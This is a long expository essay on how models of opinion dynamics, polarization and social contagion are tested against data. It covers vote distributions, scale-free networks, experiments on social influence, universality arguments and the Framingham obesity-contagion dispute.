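Fernández-Gracia and colleagues also started the model from the 2000 election results and ran it forward to 2004. They compared how far each county's vote was from the national average in the model and in reality. For 80 per cent of counties, the model's figure was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one. Most counties lean the same way from one election to the next, so copying the 2000 results might have been as accurate. The researchers did not claim to predict winners, and their model leaves out whatever moves the national vote.

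Kononovicius (2019), in *Compartmental voter model*, answered the question in their title with a model in which nobody ever changes their mind. His agents only move house. If $X_i$ agents of one type live in district $i$ and $X_j$ live in district $j$, they move from $i$ to $j$ at the rate

$$X_i(\varepsilon + X_j)$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for moves made for unrelated reasons, and the $X_j$ in the bracket means that people are drawn to places where others like them already live. In the noisy voter model, people switch opinions at a rate of the same form, with $X_i$ and $X_j$ as the numbers who hold opinions $i$ and $j$. As long as no district fills up, the two processes lead to the same family of distributions.

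Kononovicius fitted this model to parties' 1992 vote shares at 89 polling stations in Vilnius, and to the distributions of ethnic groups in London, religious groups in Leicester and occupational classes in Sheffield. It fitted all four data sets well. People don't change their ethnicity to match their neighbours', so a distribution of this shape isn't by itself evidence of persuasion.

His result is limited because he chose data in which the groups were fairly segregated and set a separate $\varepsilon$ for most groups. His districts also have no location, so the model can't reproduce the correlation with distance that Fernández-Gracia and colleagues found. Migration could still explain that correlation. Burghardt and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans move to Republican counties. To find out, a researcher would have to follow individual voters and record who moved and who changed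 their vote.

Even the shape of such data can be ambiguous. In *Modeling of the parties' vote share distributions* (2017), Kononovicius found that the beta and Weibull distributions both fitted the Lithuanian votes of 1992 well. An earlier paper, *Empirical analysis and agent-based modeling of Lithuanian parliamentary elections* (2017), prefers the beta distribution partly because a simple agent-based model produces it. That may be sensible, but the beta distribution's good fit is then hardly independent support for the model.

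### Straight lines and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. City sizes and numbers of followers are examples. The most famous heavy-tailed distribution is the power law:

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln p(x) = -\alpha \ln x + \text{constant}$$

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. For years researchers plotted their data this way and took a roughly straight line as evidence of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed that other distributions can look straight too. They drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions: a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, which does not have a heavy tail. All three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line to the histogram was unreliable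 even when the data followed a power law, giving estimates between 1.2 and 1.5 for a true exponent of 2.5.

They proposed a stricter procedure. The researcher first estimates where the tail begins and what its exponent is, then generates many artificial data sets from that power law. If no more than a tenth of them fit as badly as the real data, the researcher rejects the power law. Otherwise, the researcher compares it with other distributions using a likelihood-ratio test. Small samples remain a problem, because with only 100 observations the first test could not reject the power law for any of the three distributions.

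Much of the argument has been about networks. A node's degree is its number of links, and a network is "scale-free" if its degrees follow a power law. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made the idea famous in 1999, along with an explanation called preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Modellers often simulate opinion or contagion on these networks.

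*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied the stricter methods to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4 per cent met the paper's most demanding definition of scale-free, and 49 per cent did not meet even the weakest. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of the data sets and worse in 12 per cent, and in the rest neither fitted clearly better. If anything, the procedure favoured the power law, because it made each comparison on the part of the data that the power law fitted best.

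Network scientists objected at once. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes the most common reply, that "scale-free" is strictly defined only for an infinitely large network. On this view, a network is scale-free if its degrees would approach a power law as it kept growing in the same way, so it may not matter much if a finite sample fails a statistical test. Voitalov and colleagues, in *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) reached a similar conclusion using a method from the physics of phase transitions, which compares small samples of a network with larger ones.

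The objection is reasonable, since every real network is finite and some deviation is inevitable. But it turns a claim about data into a claim about how the network would grow, which Holme points out nobody can test if the growth wasn't recorded. The answer also depends on the criterion. *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) describes networks grown by preferential attachment that, after losing a fifth of their nodes, still counted as scale-free by one criterion but not by another.

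As Holme also argues, the exact curve matters less for most purposes than the fact that some people have vastly more contacts than others. Even if everyone agreed on the curve, we still wouldn't know what mechanism produced it. Broido and Clauset note that several processes besides preferential attachment generate power laws, while some versions of preferential attachment don't. For the same reason, a heavy tail in the activity of LLM agents would be poor evidence of how they influence one another.

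### Several routes to polarization

Polarization has even more explanations than the vote curve. In its simplest form, it means that a population has split into two opposed camps, and at least four kinds of rule can produce that split. Agents may be repelled by opinions far from their own. They may ignore such opinions, as in bounded-confidence models. Some agents may be too stubborn to change their opinions, which keeps each camp in place permanently. Or agents may exchange arguments mostly with those who already agree with them, and so keep collecting reasons for their own side. Starnini and colleagues add recommendation algorithms as another possible cause.

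A snapshot of the two camps looks much the same in every case. The rules differ in what happens when two agents meet:

| Rule | Two opponents meet | Two like-minded agents meet |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | They move further apart | They move closer together |
| Bounded confidence | Nothing happens | They move closer together |
| Stubborn agents | Only the open-minded one moves, towards the other | Little changes |
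| Exchange of arguments | Both may become more moderate | Both may become more extreme |

This is why models that all end in polarization can point to opposite policies, as in Flache and colleagues' example of algorithms that show people like-minded content. Experiments in which people actually meet are much more informative here than another simulation that ends in polarization.

### When a pattern does count

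Patterns are still useful, but they are better for ruling models out than for singling one out. Lasting disagreement is enough to reject DeGroot's model for any group that is well connected and has had plenty of time to talk. Similarly, Burghardt and colleagues could not match the vote curve on networks where everyone had a similar number of contacts, whatever other settings they chose. Their model and the word-of-mouth model both needed a few people with very many contacts, so the vote curve gives some support to that assumption, even though it can't be used to tell the two models apart.

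Several patterns together can provide stronger evidence than one. In pattern-oriented modelling, ecologists test whether a model reproduces several patterns at different levels, such as individual behaviour, group structure and change over time, even if each pattern would be weak evidence alone. Suppose three patterns each have a probability of 0.9 under one model and 0.5 under its rival. If the patterns are independent under both models, observing all three gives a likelihood ratio of $1.8^3$, or about 5.8, in favour of the first model. The gain is smaller if the patterns tend to occur together anyway, or if the modeller tuned the model to all three.

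*A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) gives an example from elections. Vote shares in different places tend to rise and fall together, and their distribution has a single peak. In a threshold model where people decide independently, changes in vote shares in different places are unrelated. With enough social influence to link them, the distribution no longer has a single peak. A threshold model can reproduce either pattern but not both, while a version of the voter model can reproduce both.

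Network models can also be tested against the age of the nodes. Preferential attachment gives the oldest websites a head start, so they should have the most links. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) recounts an early dispute over data in which the best-connected sites were not necessarily the oldest. Defenders of the model answered that it was meant to explain only the distribution of links, and that particular cases would need extra features. That is a fair answer, but each added feature is one more thing that can be adjusted to fit the data.

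A pattern is the strongest evidence for a model when the model implies it before anyone has looked for it. Fortunato and Castellano's word-of-mouth model of elections has one success of roughly this kind. For a single long list of candidates, the model gives a power-law tail instead of a lognormal one, and the lognormal shape appears only after averaging over the real mixture of list sizes. Critics had treated the tail as a defect. Palombi and Toti (2016), in *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections*, then looked at lists with more than 30 candidates and found such a tail in Italy, with similar results in Poland and Estonia. They could not explain why Finland was an exception. Fortunato and Castellano had not tuned their model to produce this tail, so it is better evidence than the original match. It would favour their model over the one with competing candidates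 only if that model failed to produce the same tail.

Modellers can also remove parts of a model to see which ones matter. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) compares a model of how jurors change their votes with three null models, and with versions without herding, growing stubbornness or other ingredients. The full model fitted significantly better than all of them. A model with more parameters will usually fit somewhat better, so the next step would be to validate the full model on other trials.

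## Are people anything like the agents in the models, and does it matter?

Because very different rules can produce the same large-scale pattern, the best evidence about a rule comes from watching how individual people respond to one another. Psychologists, economists and some modellers have run such experiments, and the standard rules only partly fit the results. Many physicists reply that the mismatch need not matter, since the large-scale behaviour of a magnet hardly depends on the details of its atoms.

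### Assumptions that came with the physics

Some of the models' assumptions came from the mathematics of magnets and have little to do with psychology. Sobkowicz goes through them in *Whither Now, Opinion Modelers?* (2020), including the assumption that a group has a temperature. A magnet's temperature can be measured with a thermometer, but the "social temperature" of an opinion model stands for how often people change their minds at random, and Sobkowicz asks how one would measure that.

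Most opinion models begin with random opinions, much as physicists who study magnets usually begin with hot, disordered spins and let them cool. Real people, however, already live and work among others who share many of their views. The starting opinions can decide the result. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a threshold of 0.25, a large population spread evenly over the scale reaches consensus, but if half of the same population starts at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, nobody ever moves. Modellers hope that the final state will be much the same wherever they begin, but Sobkowicz warns that this is "by no means assured".

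A simulation step has no fixed length in real time either. It might stand for one message in an online argument or for a whole election campaign, and simulations run for hundreds to tens of thousands of steps per agent. If a step is a serious conversation about politics, and people have one a week, 10,000 steps take about 190 years. Physicists let a model run that long because they want its final, stable state. Sobkowicz suspects that most social situations may never reach such a state, and that they look stable only because researchers don't watch for long enough. He suggests, for example, studying online discussions, where each message can count as one step, and checking whether the model produces the observed changes in a realistic number of steps.

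### Does disagreement push people apart?

Two agents who strongly disagree move further apart in repulsion models and ignore each other in bounded confidence models. Takács, Flache and Mäs tested both ideas in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016).

Their first experiment used data from 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen, who rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's answer to one of the questions, with no other information about that person, and answered the question again. They did this seven to nine times with different issues and people, which produced 617 exchanges.

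On average, the students moved towards the other person, and they moved further when they disagreed more. According to the fitted equation, a student 50 points away from the other person moved about 10 points closer, and one 90 points away moved about 19 points closer. But students who already agreed with the other person moved away by about 4 points on average, and the equation predicts movement towards the other person only when the gap is more than about 13 points. Repulsion models instead predict movement away from distant opinions, and the students moved towards even the most distant ones. The result therefore counts against both rules and, apart from the shift at small distances, is close to DeGroot's averaging.

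In the second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions with a real partner over a computer, for a total of 850 exchanges. In about half of them, the researchers tried to make the partner unlikeable, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game or had chosen to send a stigmatizing message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 33 per cent of these students moved towards it, 58 per cent didn't change and 9 per cent moved away. Without this attempt to create dislike, the figures were 35, 58 and 7 per cent.

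This is good evidence that disagreement alone doesn't repel people, but much weaker evidence about political enemies. The students still gave the supposedly unlikeable partners an average of 57 out of 100 for likeability, on the friendly side of neutral, and the researchers deliberately avoided mentioning parties or other groups. The slope in the first experiment may also be too steep. People whose first answer was unusually extreme tend to give a milder one when asked again, which can look like a move towards a distant partner. Even the control condition in the second experiment showed students a partner's opinion, so we can't use it to measure the size of this effect.

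People also respond in different ways, which averages don't show. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) describes an experiment in which Chacoma and Zanette sorted responses into keeping one's opinion, compromising and adopting the other person's opinion. Keeping was the most common response and adopting the least common. The response depended on how confident people were relative to the other person, and had no significant correlation with the distance between the two opinions. Peralta and colleagues cite the experiment as partial support for bounded confidence, but in the usual bounded-confidence models that distance decides the response.

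*A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model* builds the results from Groningen into a simulation. Once the agents follow the experimental data, the uncertainties that limit whom they listen to in the original model no longer play a role.

But if people who disagree move towards each other, why don't they all end up close together? Another result from Groningen may explain it. Takács and colleagues found that a second round of influence had a much smaller effect than the first, whereas most models keep the strength of influence constant. Suppose two people start at 0 and 1, and each moves 20 per cent of the way towards the other in their first exchange, 10 per cent in the second, 5 per cent in the third, and so on. The gap between them shrinks to 0.6, 0.48 and 0.43, and levels off at about 0.39. They never agree, even though neither ignores the other or moves away. The halving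 is invented rather than measured, but the example shows that lasting disagreement doesn't require a threshold or repulsion.

People may respond differently to strangers' opinions on a screen than to posts on a social network. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) describes a range of possible responses to online content, from attraction to repulsion, and shows in simulations that they lead to competing predictions for the whole group. Researchers therefore have to measure the response where people encounter the content.

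### Do people average or reason?

DeGroot's agents average the opinions they hear without asking where they came from. If three friends repeat the same rumour, a DeGroot agent counts it three times. A Bayesian agent tries to work out what independent information is behind each opinion, and counts the rumour once. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) tested which kind of agent people resemble, in an experiment with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City.

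People played in groups of seven and couldn't see or talk to each other. The researchers showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed, and picked one at random. Each person got a private clue about which bag it was, which was right with probability 5/7, and guessed. In later rounds they saw their neighbours' earlier guesses, but not their clues, and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average, and a correct guess could earn the villagers nearly a day's wage.

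The researchers designed the networks so that the two kinds of learner would behave differently. Consider three people who are all linked to each other and have one outside contact each. If all three guess "yellow", each of them sees at least three yellow votes out of four, counting their own. DeGroot learners, who in this game follow the majority, will then guess "yellow" forever, even if the bag is blue. Bayesian learners can change their guess, because they realize that their friends' repeated guesses contain no new information.

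Such cliques of Indian villagers stuck to the wrong guess in 95 per cent of the cases where Bayesian learners would have changed their minds. The Mexican students did so in 30 per cent, a figure based on only 33 cases. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrected a theorem about when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour, but this doesn't change the estimates.

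DeGroot's rule describes the villagers fairly well and perhaps half of the students. The two groups differed in much more than education, so education may not explain the gap. Since the share of people who follow the rule varies so much between two samples, a modeller can't measure it in one group and assume it holds in others.

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) also supports naive learning. People guessed one after another and saw some of the earlier guesses. Seeing others' guesses improved the accuracy of the last eight people twice as much on a sparse network as on a dense one. Naive learners should show this pattern, because on a dense network they count the first few guesses over and over. The researchers chose the last eight people's accuracy as their measure before the experiment, but they didn't directly test other explanations of individual behaviour.

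Unlike many political arguments, these games have a right answer. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, tested their own rule on people discussing issues in groups of two, three and four. They first checked implications that hold whatever weights people give each other. One is that nobody can end up outside the group's initial range of opinions, because the equation makes every later opinion a weighted average of the members' first opinions. The rule would be wrong for a group whose members all ended up more extreme than any of them had been at the start.

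They then used the participants' reports to check how accurately the rule predicted final opinions. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) counts the rule as experimentally validated for small and medium-sized groups, which is more validation than most of its rivals have. However, people can report how much someone influenced them only after they have talked. Weights from such reports can help describe what happened in a group, but a forecast for a new group would need weights from another source. Results from groups of four also may not hold for a country.

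Deriving a rule from an experiment doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Carpentras and his colleagues derived one this way in 2022, but their model predicted European Social Survey results no better than assuming no change. In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) try to connect individual behaviour to the distribution of opinions. In their model, people exchange arguments and are biased in how they process them. Banisch and Shamon calibrated this bias with data from a survey experiment, then compared the model's opinion distributions with real ones. This is a harder test than matching the distributions alone, because the modeller can't choose whatever bias gives the best fit.

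### What one number leaves out

A model that reduces an opinion to one number or label leaves out confidence, which predicted people's responses better than the distance between opinions did in Chacoma and Zanette's experiment. It also leaves out whether someone was persuaded or is just going along with the group. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2019), in *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation*, point out that people conform more when they answer in front of others than when they write their answers anonymously. A model that records only public answers would therefore count some people who privately disagree as having changed their minds.

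A single response may not show whether a person is independent, meaning that they ignore the group, or anticonformist, meaning that they do the opposite of what the group wants. Someone who says yes, hears a group say no, and still says yes could be either. To find out which, an experimenter has to expose the same person to a group that says yes. An independent person will still say yes, and an anticonformist will switch to no.

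Researchers also have to measure people's opinions, usually with a questionnaire. In *Propagation of measurement error in opinion dynamics models*, Carpentras and Quayle (2022) simulated how three kinds of measurement error affect the predictions of Deffuant's model. Rounding answers to a few options had almost no effect on the predictions if the scale had at least four points. Random noise led to prediction errors of up to 40 per cent, and distortion, where the steps on the scale are unequal, led to errors of up to 80 per cent.

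Distortion does so much damage because bounded confidence depends on exact distances. In the earlier example, three people at 0, 0.4 and 1 follow Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a threshold of 0.5, and the middle person joins the one at 0. If the questionnaire's wording shifts the middle person's answer to 0.55, the three are still in the right order, but the middle person is now too far from 0 and within 0.5 of 1, and so joins the one at 1 instead. The survey answers would not reveal the mistake, since they only put people in order.

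### The defence from universality

Physicists know their agents look crude. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron ask in a subtitle whether the "statistical physics of opinion formation", which they abbreviate to SPOOF, is a spoof. They answer that general laws can be found only in simple models, and that social scientists use equally simple ones, such as Duncan Watts's threshold model of contagion. Psychology also supports some simple rules. In conformity experiments, a unanimous group of three to five people has more influence than one or two people, further members add little, and a single dissenter greatly weakens the effect. The q-voter model captures part of this pattern because its agents yield only to a unanimous group.

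The stronger argument is universality. Castellano and colleagues argue that large-scale behaviour usually depends only on a few general features, such as symmetry and the number of dimensions, and not on what each particle or person does in detail. In magnets this is well established. Let $m$ be the strength of magnetization, which is 0 when up and down cancel out and 1 when all spins agree. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$,

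$$m \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$$

For the two-dimensional Ising model, $\beta$ is exactly 1/8, whether the spins sit on a square or a triangular grid. In three dimensions it is about 0.33. A fluid contains no spins, but the same value describes how the densities of a liquid and its vapour approach each other near their critical point.

Physicists can explain this with a procedure called renormalization. Near $T_c$, patches of aligned spins become far larger than the distance between atoms, so one can replace each small block of spins with a single average spin, rescale the grid, and repeat. With each repetition, most details of the original interaction matter less, until only features such as the dimension and the symmetry between up and down still affect the result.

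But universality doesn't extend to a magnet's critical temperature, which is 2.27 $J/k_B$ on the square grid and 3.64 $J/k_B$ on the triangular one. An employer who wants to know how much discontent will set off a strike is asking for the tipping point, which depends on the details even in the simplest magnet.

Groups of people also probably don't meet the conditions. A gram of iron contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, while a village or an online forum may have a few hundred members. The argument applies close to a critical point, and hardly anyone has shown that a real society is near one. People also have acquaintances far away, and some people have vastly more acquaintances than others, so there may be no sensible way to divide a society into similar blocks and average over them. Societies are also out of equilibrium, but this is less of a problem because physicists have found universality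 in systems out of equilibrium too, the voter model being a standard example.

Many opinion models treat yes and no as interchangeable, a symmetry that matters even by the physicists' own criteria. In real disputes, however, one side often has law, habit or prejudice behind it. Galam's rule for tied groups breaks the symmetry by favouring the status quo, which raises the initial support a reform needs to win from 50 to 77 per cent.

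Philosophers use the term "minimal model" for a deliberately crude model that still explains something. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have argued that such a model explains a real system only if we can show why the details it omits make no difference. Renormalization shows this for magnets. Nobody has an equivalent argument for most opinion models, so modelers who appeal to universality are hoping that the omitted details make no difference for people either.

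Merdes (2016), in *Persons and Particles*, shows how badly an analogy with physics can go wrong if nobody checks what it means. The example is a model that borrows its rule from the exchange of energy between colliding particles. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and when agent $i$ meets agent $j$,

$$O_i(t+1) = \lambda\, O_i(t) + \epsilon\, \lambda\, O_j(t)$$

where $\lambda$ is "conviction", the same for everyone, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Take two people with a mildly favourable opinion of 0.1 and a conviction of 1. Since $\epsilon$ averages 0.5, their first meeting moves them to about 0.15, and further meetings take them all the way to 1. Two enthusiasts at 1 with a conviction of 0.4 move to about 0.6 and end up indifferent. Merdes finds these stories implausible as accounts of people, and argues that the model can't be defended as a mere tool for fitting data either,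 because there is no way to measure conviction and the model can't produce two lasting camps. This is a case study of one model, and Merdes doesn't claim that all of sociophysics is like it.

### What a little randomness does

A little randomness changes the main conclusion of Axelrod's model, so small details can matter. Suppose culture has three features, and everyone in one region has the traits (1, 1, 1) while everyone in the next has (2, 2, 2). Without random changes, the border between them is permanent.

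If one person at the border changes a trait by chance, from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), they still share two of three traits with their old neighbours but now also share one with the person across the border. Copying within the region usually undoes the change. But occasionally the person copies a second trait from across the border, becomes (2, 2, 1), and is then more like the other side. If enough people follow, one region absorbs the other.

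Borders disappear much more easily than they form. In a population where everyone is (2, 2, 2), a person who changes one trait by chance still shares the other two with everybody and keeps interacting with them. A new border would form only if neighbours came to differ on all three traits before copying removed the differences.

In *Global culture* (2003), Konstantin Klemm and three colleagues showed that the outcome of Axelrod's model depends on how often people change at random. If these changes are rare enough for the population to settle between them, it ends up with one culture, however many traits are possible. If they are more frequent, new differences accumulate, and the population stays diverse but keeps changing. A larger population takes longer to settle, so the same rate of random change could unify a village and leave a country diverse. Axelrod's fixed patchwork of cultures lasts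 only if people never change at random. To predict which of the other two outcomes will occur, a researcher would have to measure how often people change at random and how much real time a simulation step represents.

Noise also changes what bounded confidence predicts, and the kind of noise matters. *Noisy Deffuant's bounded confidence model*, an online explainer, describes one common kind. With a small probability $p$, an agent replaces its opinion with one chosen at random from the whole scale. Otherwise it meets another agent as usual. Some of the agents that change opinion this way land between two clusters and can influence both, so the clusters are no longer isolated from each other.

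Such noise also makes the population forget where it started. Ordinary meetings in Deffuant's model leave the average opinion unchanged, while the random choices pull it towards the middle of the scale. After $t$ rounds, in each of which the computer picks every agent once on average, the expected average is

$$0.5 + (\text{starting average} - 0.5)\, e^{-pt}$$

If $p$ is 0.01 and the starting average is 0.7, the average drops to 0.57 after 100 rounds and to 0.50 after 500. It drops because the modeller has assumed that new opinions are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, not because anyone has been persuaded of the moderate view. If new opinions fell only between 0.6 and 1, the average would drift to 0.8 instead.

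Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise and opinion dynamics*, consider noise that comes from ambiguity in communication. When people also have a confirmation bias, this ambiguity promotes consensus on the majority's side. It therefore strengthens the initial majority, which another kind of randomness erases.

### Which conclusions survive a change of detail

Modellers can find out which details matter by changing one at a time, and some turn out not to matter. Peralta and colleagues report that the voter model behaves much the same with two opinions as with many, once the modeller rescales the parameters. A yes-or-no model may therefore be enough for a question about blind copying.

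Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron give an example in which the answer depends on the model. Psychologists have long argued about whether personality or the situation does more to determine behaviour. In a q-voter model, a fifth of the agents can always be nonconformists, or every agent can be a nonconformist a fifth of the time. Running or solving both versions shows that they look the same at the macro level if nonconformists oppose the group, but can differ in the type of transition between agreement and disorder if nonconformists ignore it.

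The way influence grows with the number of people who hold an opinion matters even more. Suppose that people switch to the opposite opinion at a rate proportional to $y^\alpha$, where $y$ is the share of the population that holds it. If 30 per cent say yes, the flows in the two directions are:

| $\alpha$ | From no to yes | From yes to no | The minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Grows |
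| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Drifts by chance |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | Shrinks |

The middle row is the voter model. A slightly lower $\alpha$ lets both opinions survive, and a slightly higher one drives a fully mixed population to consensus. According to Peralta and colleagues, psychologists disagree about whether $\alpha$ is above or below 1 for people. The experiments give conflicting results, perhaps because some used questions on which people had no firm opinion beforehand. One data set seemed to put $\alpha$ above 1, but a value of exactly 1 was hard to rule out.

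What people can tell each other also affects whether they learn the truth. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that a large population of DeGroot learners eventually learns the truth if they can share their exact degree of belief, but some may stay wrong for ever if they can share only a yes or a no. In a simulation of the yes-or-no case on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, an average of 20 to 25 per cent stayed wrong.

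Such changes matter least for claims about what could happen. For example, people can influence each other constantly and still disagree if they cling to their first opinions, if influence weakens with repetition, or if new differences keep appearing. It is much riskier to use a model to predict how many camps a society will have, how long they will last or how many people it takes to tip it. Those answers change with the threshold, the noise, the network and the shape of the response, so they are of little use unless someone has measured these in the group concerned.

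## Does behaviour spread through social networks like an infection?

Contagion models assume that one person's behaviour changes another's. Researchers have to show that this influence exists before they can measure its strength, and that is hard because friends resemble each other for many other reasons. The best-known dispute over the evidence began in 2007 with a claim that obesity spreads through social networks.

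### The Framingham study

The Framingham Heart Study has examined people from a Massachusetts town and their descendants since 1948. To keep track of participants, its staff wrote down the names of each person's relatives and of a close friend who would know where to find them. *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) used these records to reconstruct a social network of 12,067 people, whose weight doctors had measured repeatedly between 1971 and 2003.

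Christakis, a sociologist, and Fowler, a political scientist, first compared this network with copies in which they had shuffled who was obese. An obese person's contacts were about 45 per cent more likely to be obese in the real network than in the shuffled ones. The increase was about 20 per cent for contacts of contacts and 10 per cent one step further, and the association disappeared at the fourth step. The two later called this pattern "three degrees of influence".

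Influence is only one possible explanation for it. Another is homophily, since people may befriend others who are already like them. Friends may also share an environment, such as a street where a fast-food restaurant has just opened. To separate the three, Christakis and Fowler fitted an equation for the probability $p$ that a person is obese at a given examination:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 F_{\text{now}} + b_2 F_{\text{before}} + b_3 Y_{\text{before}} + \dots$$

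$F$ is 1 if the friend is obese and 0 if not, $Y$ is defined the same way for the person, and the dots stand for age, sex, education and the date. Christakis and Fowler used $b_1$ to measure influence and included $F_{\text{before}}$ to remove the effect of homophily.

Christakis and Fowler estimated that a person's risk of becoming obese rose by 57 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 123) if someone they had named as a friend became obese. If the two had named each other, it rose by 171 per cent (59 to 326). The increase was 40 per cent for siblings and 37 per cent for spouses, and they found no effect between immediate neighbours.

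To separate influence from the effects of a shared environment, they looked at who had named whom as a friend. A change in the shared environment, such as a new restaurant, should affect both friends equally. But they found that a friend who named someone without being named back had no statistically significant effect on that person. They reasoned that people imitate those they look up to, and may not look up to everyone who counts them as a friend.

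### Acne, headaches and height

In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the same kind of analysis to traits that people are unlikely to catch from their friends, using data on 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents. An adolescent's odds of having acne were 62 per cent higher if a friend had it, and the odds of having headaches were 47 per cent higher if a friend had them. Each extra centimetre in a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of a centimetre in the adolescent's height. When they adjusted for differences in environment, all three effects became smaller and statistically insignificant. Hainmueller (2009), in *Is Height Contagious?*, compares this to a placebo test, in which a method loses credibility if it finds an effect where there is none.

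In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler (2011) replied that the acne and headache results had never been significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This is correct, because the 95 per cent intervals for the odds ratios, 0.91 to 2.89 for acne and 0.93 to 2.33 for headaches, both include 1, the value for no effect. But the height result was clearly significant. Christakis and Fowler suggested that it might be partly real, because friends share exercise and smoking habits that affect growth, and because adolescents with tall friends may exaggerate their own height. That is possible, but if even height can be contagious, it is hard to think of a placebo test that the method could fail.

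Their better defence comes from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for each result. The effects on obesity and quitting smoking were "reasonably robust", those on happiness and loneliness were less so, and those on acne, headaches and height were easy to explain away. So the method can produce false effects, but the effect on obesity isn't necessarily one of them.

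### Does it matter who named whom?

The mathematician Russell Lyons (2011) points out in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* that the argument about direction depends on the difference between two very imprecise estimates. The effect was 57 per cent for a friend the person had named and 13 per cent for a friend who had named the person. The confidence interval for the second appears to run from −28 to 68 per cent, so each estimate lies within the other's interval, and the difference could be due to chance. Christakis and Fowler answered that the effects kept appearing in the same order for other behaviours and in a second data set, with the largest for mutual friends, then named friends, then friends who did the naming.

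But Lyons also showed that this order would appear without any influence. Suppose four people exercise for 0, 3, 5 and 6 hours a week, and each names the person most like them. The first names the second, the second names the third, and the third and fourth name each other. The mutual friends are one hour apart. The second person is two hours from the third, whom they named, and three hours from the first, who named them. If exercise affects weight, then of these three pairs, the mutual friends will be most alike in weight and the first and second people least alike. A shared environment would give the same order if the four people lived at these distances along a road, each named their nearest neighbour, and people living closer together had surroundings with more similar effects on weight.

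Lyons's most technical objection is that the equation contradicts itself. Suppose Frank names Linda, and Linda names Mary. Frank's equation includes Linda's present weight, so it implies that her weight helps predict his even when we know everyone else's. Linda's equation includes Mary's weight but not Frank's, so it implies that Frank's weight doesn't help predict hers once we know everyone else's. These can't both be true, because if one weight helps predict another, the reverse also holds. The equations are consistent only if $b_1$ is zero. Christakis and Fowler replied that they had also related a friend's earlier weight change to a person's later one, which avoids this problem. They found effects of similar size, though with less statistical power. They also cited simulations in which their usual method was good at detecting influence even when people chose friends by a hidden trait.

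Friends who lived hundreds of miles apart resembled each other as much as friends who lived close together, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from this. Christakis and Fowler saw it as evidence against a shared local environment as the cause, and suggested that friends pass on a norm about acceptable weight, which doesn't require frequent meetings. Lyons thought it pointed to homophily, since influence should weaken when friends rarely see each other.

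The friendship data were also incomplete. Participants had on average only 0.7 recorded friendships with others in the study, so two people who appeared to be three steps apart might have been friends. Christakis and Fowler answered that obesity and other traits also cluster out to three steps in networks with nearly complete records. This supports the pattern but not their explanation of it, because if friends are alike for any reason, friends of friends will usually be somewhat alike too.

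### The hidden trait

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, made a more general argument. They begin with the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy called Ian might say yes because Joey influences him, or because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills. In the second case, the causes look like this:

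$$\text{Joey jumps} \leftarrow \text{Joey's daring} \rightarrow \text{friendship} \leftarrow \text{Ian's daring} \rightarrow \text{Ian jumps}$$

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and none runs from Joey's jump to Ian's. But daring people befriend each other, so one friend's daring is evidence of the other's, which it wouldn't be in a random pair of people. A study of contagion between friends includes only pairs who are friends, so Joey's jump is evidence that he is daring, and therefore that Ian is daring too and will jump.

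Suppose that half of all people are daring, and that in 80 per cent of friendships, both people are daring or neither is. Each summer, daring people jump with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.1. If Joey jumped last summer, the chance that his friend Ian jumps this summer is 38 per cent. If Joey didn't jump, it is 27 per cent. Ian is over 40 per cent more likely to jump if Joey did, even though neither influences the other.

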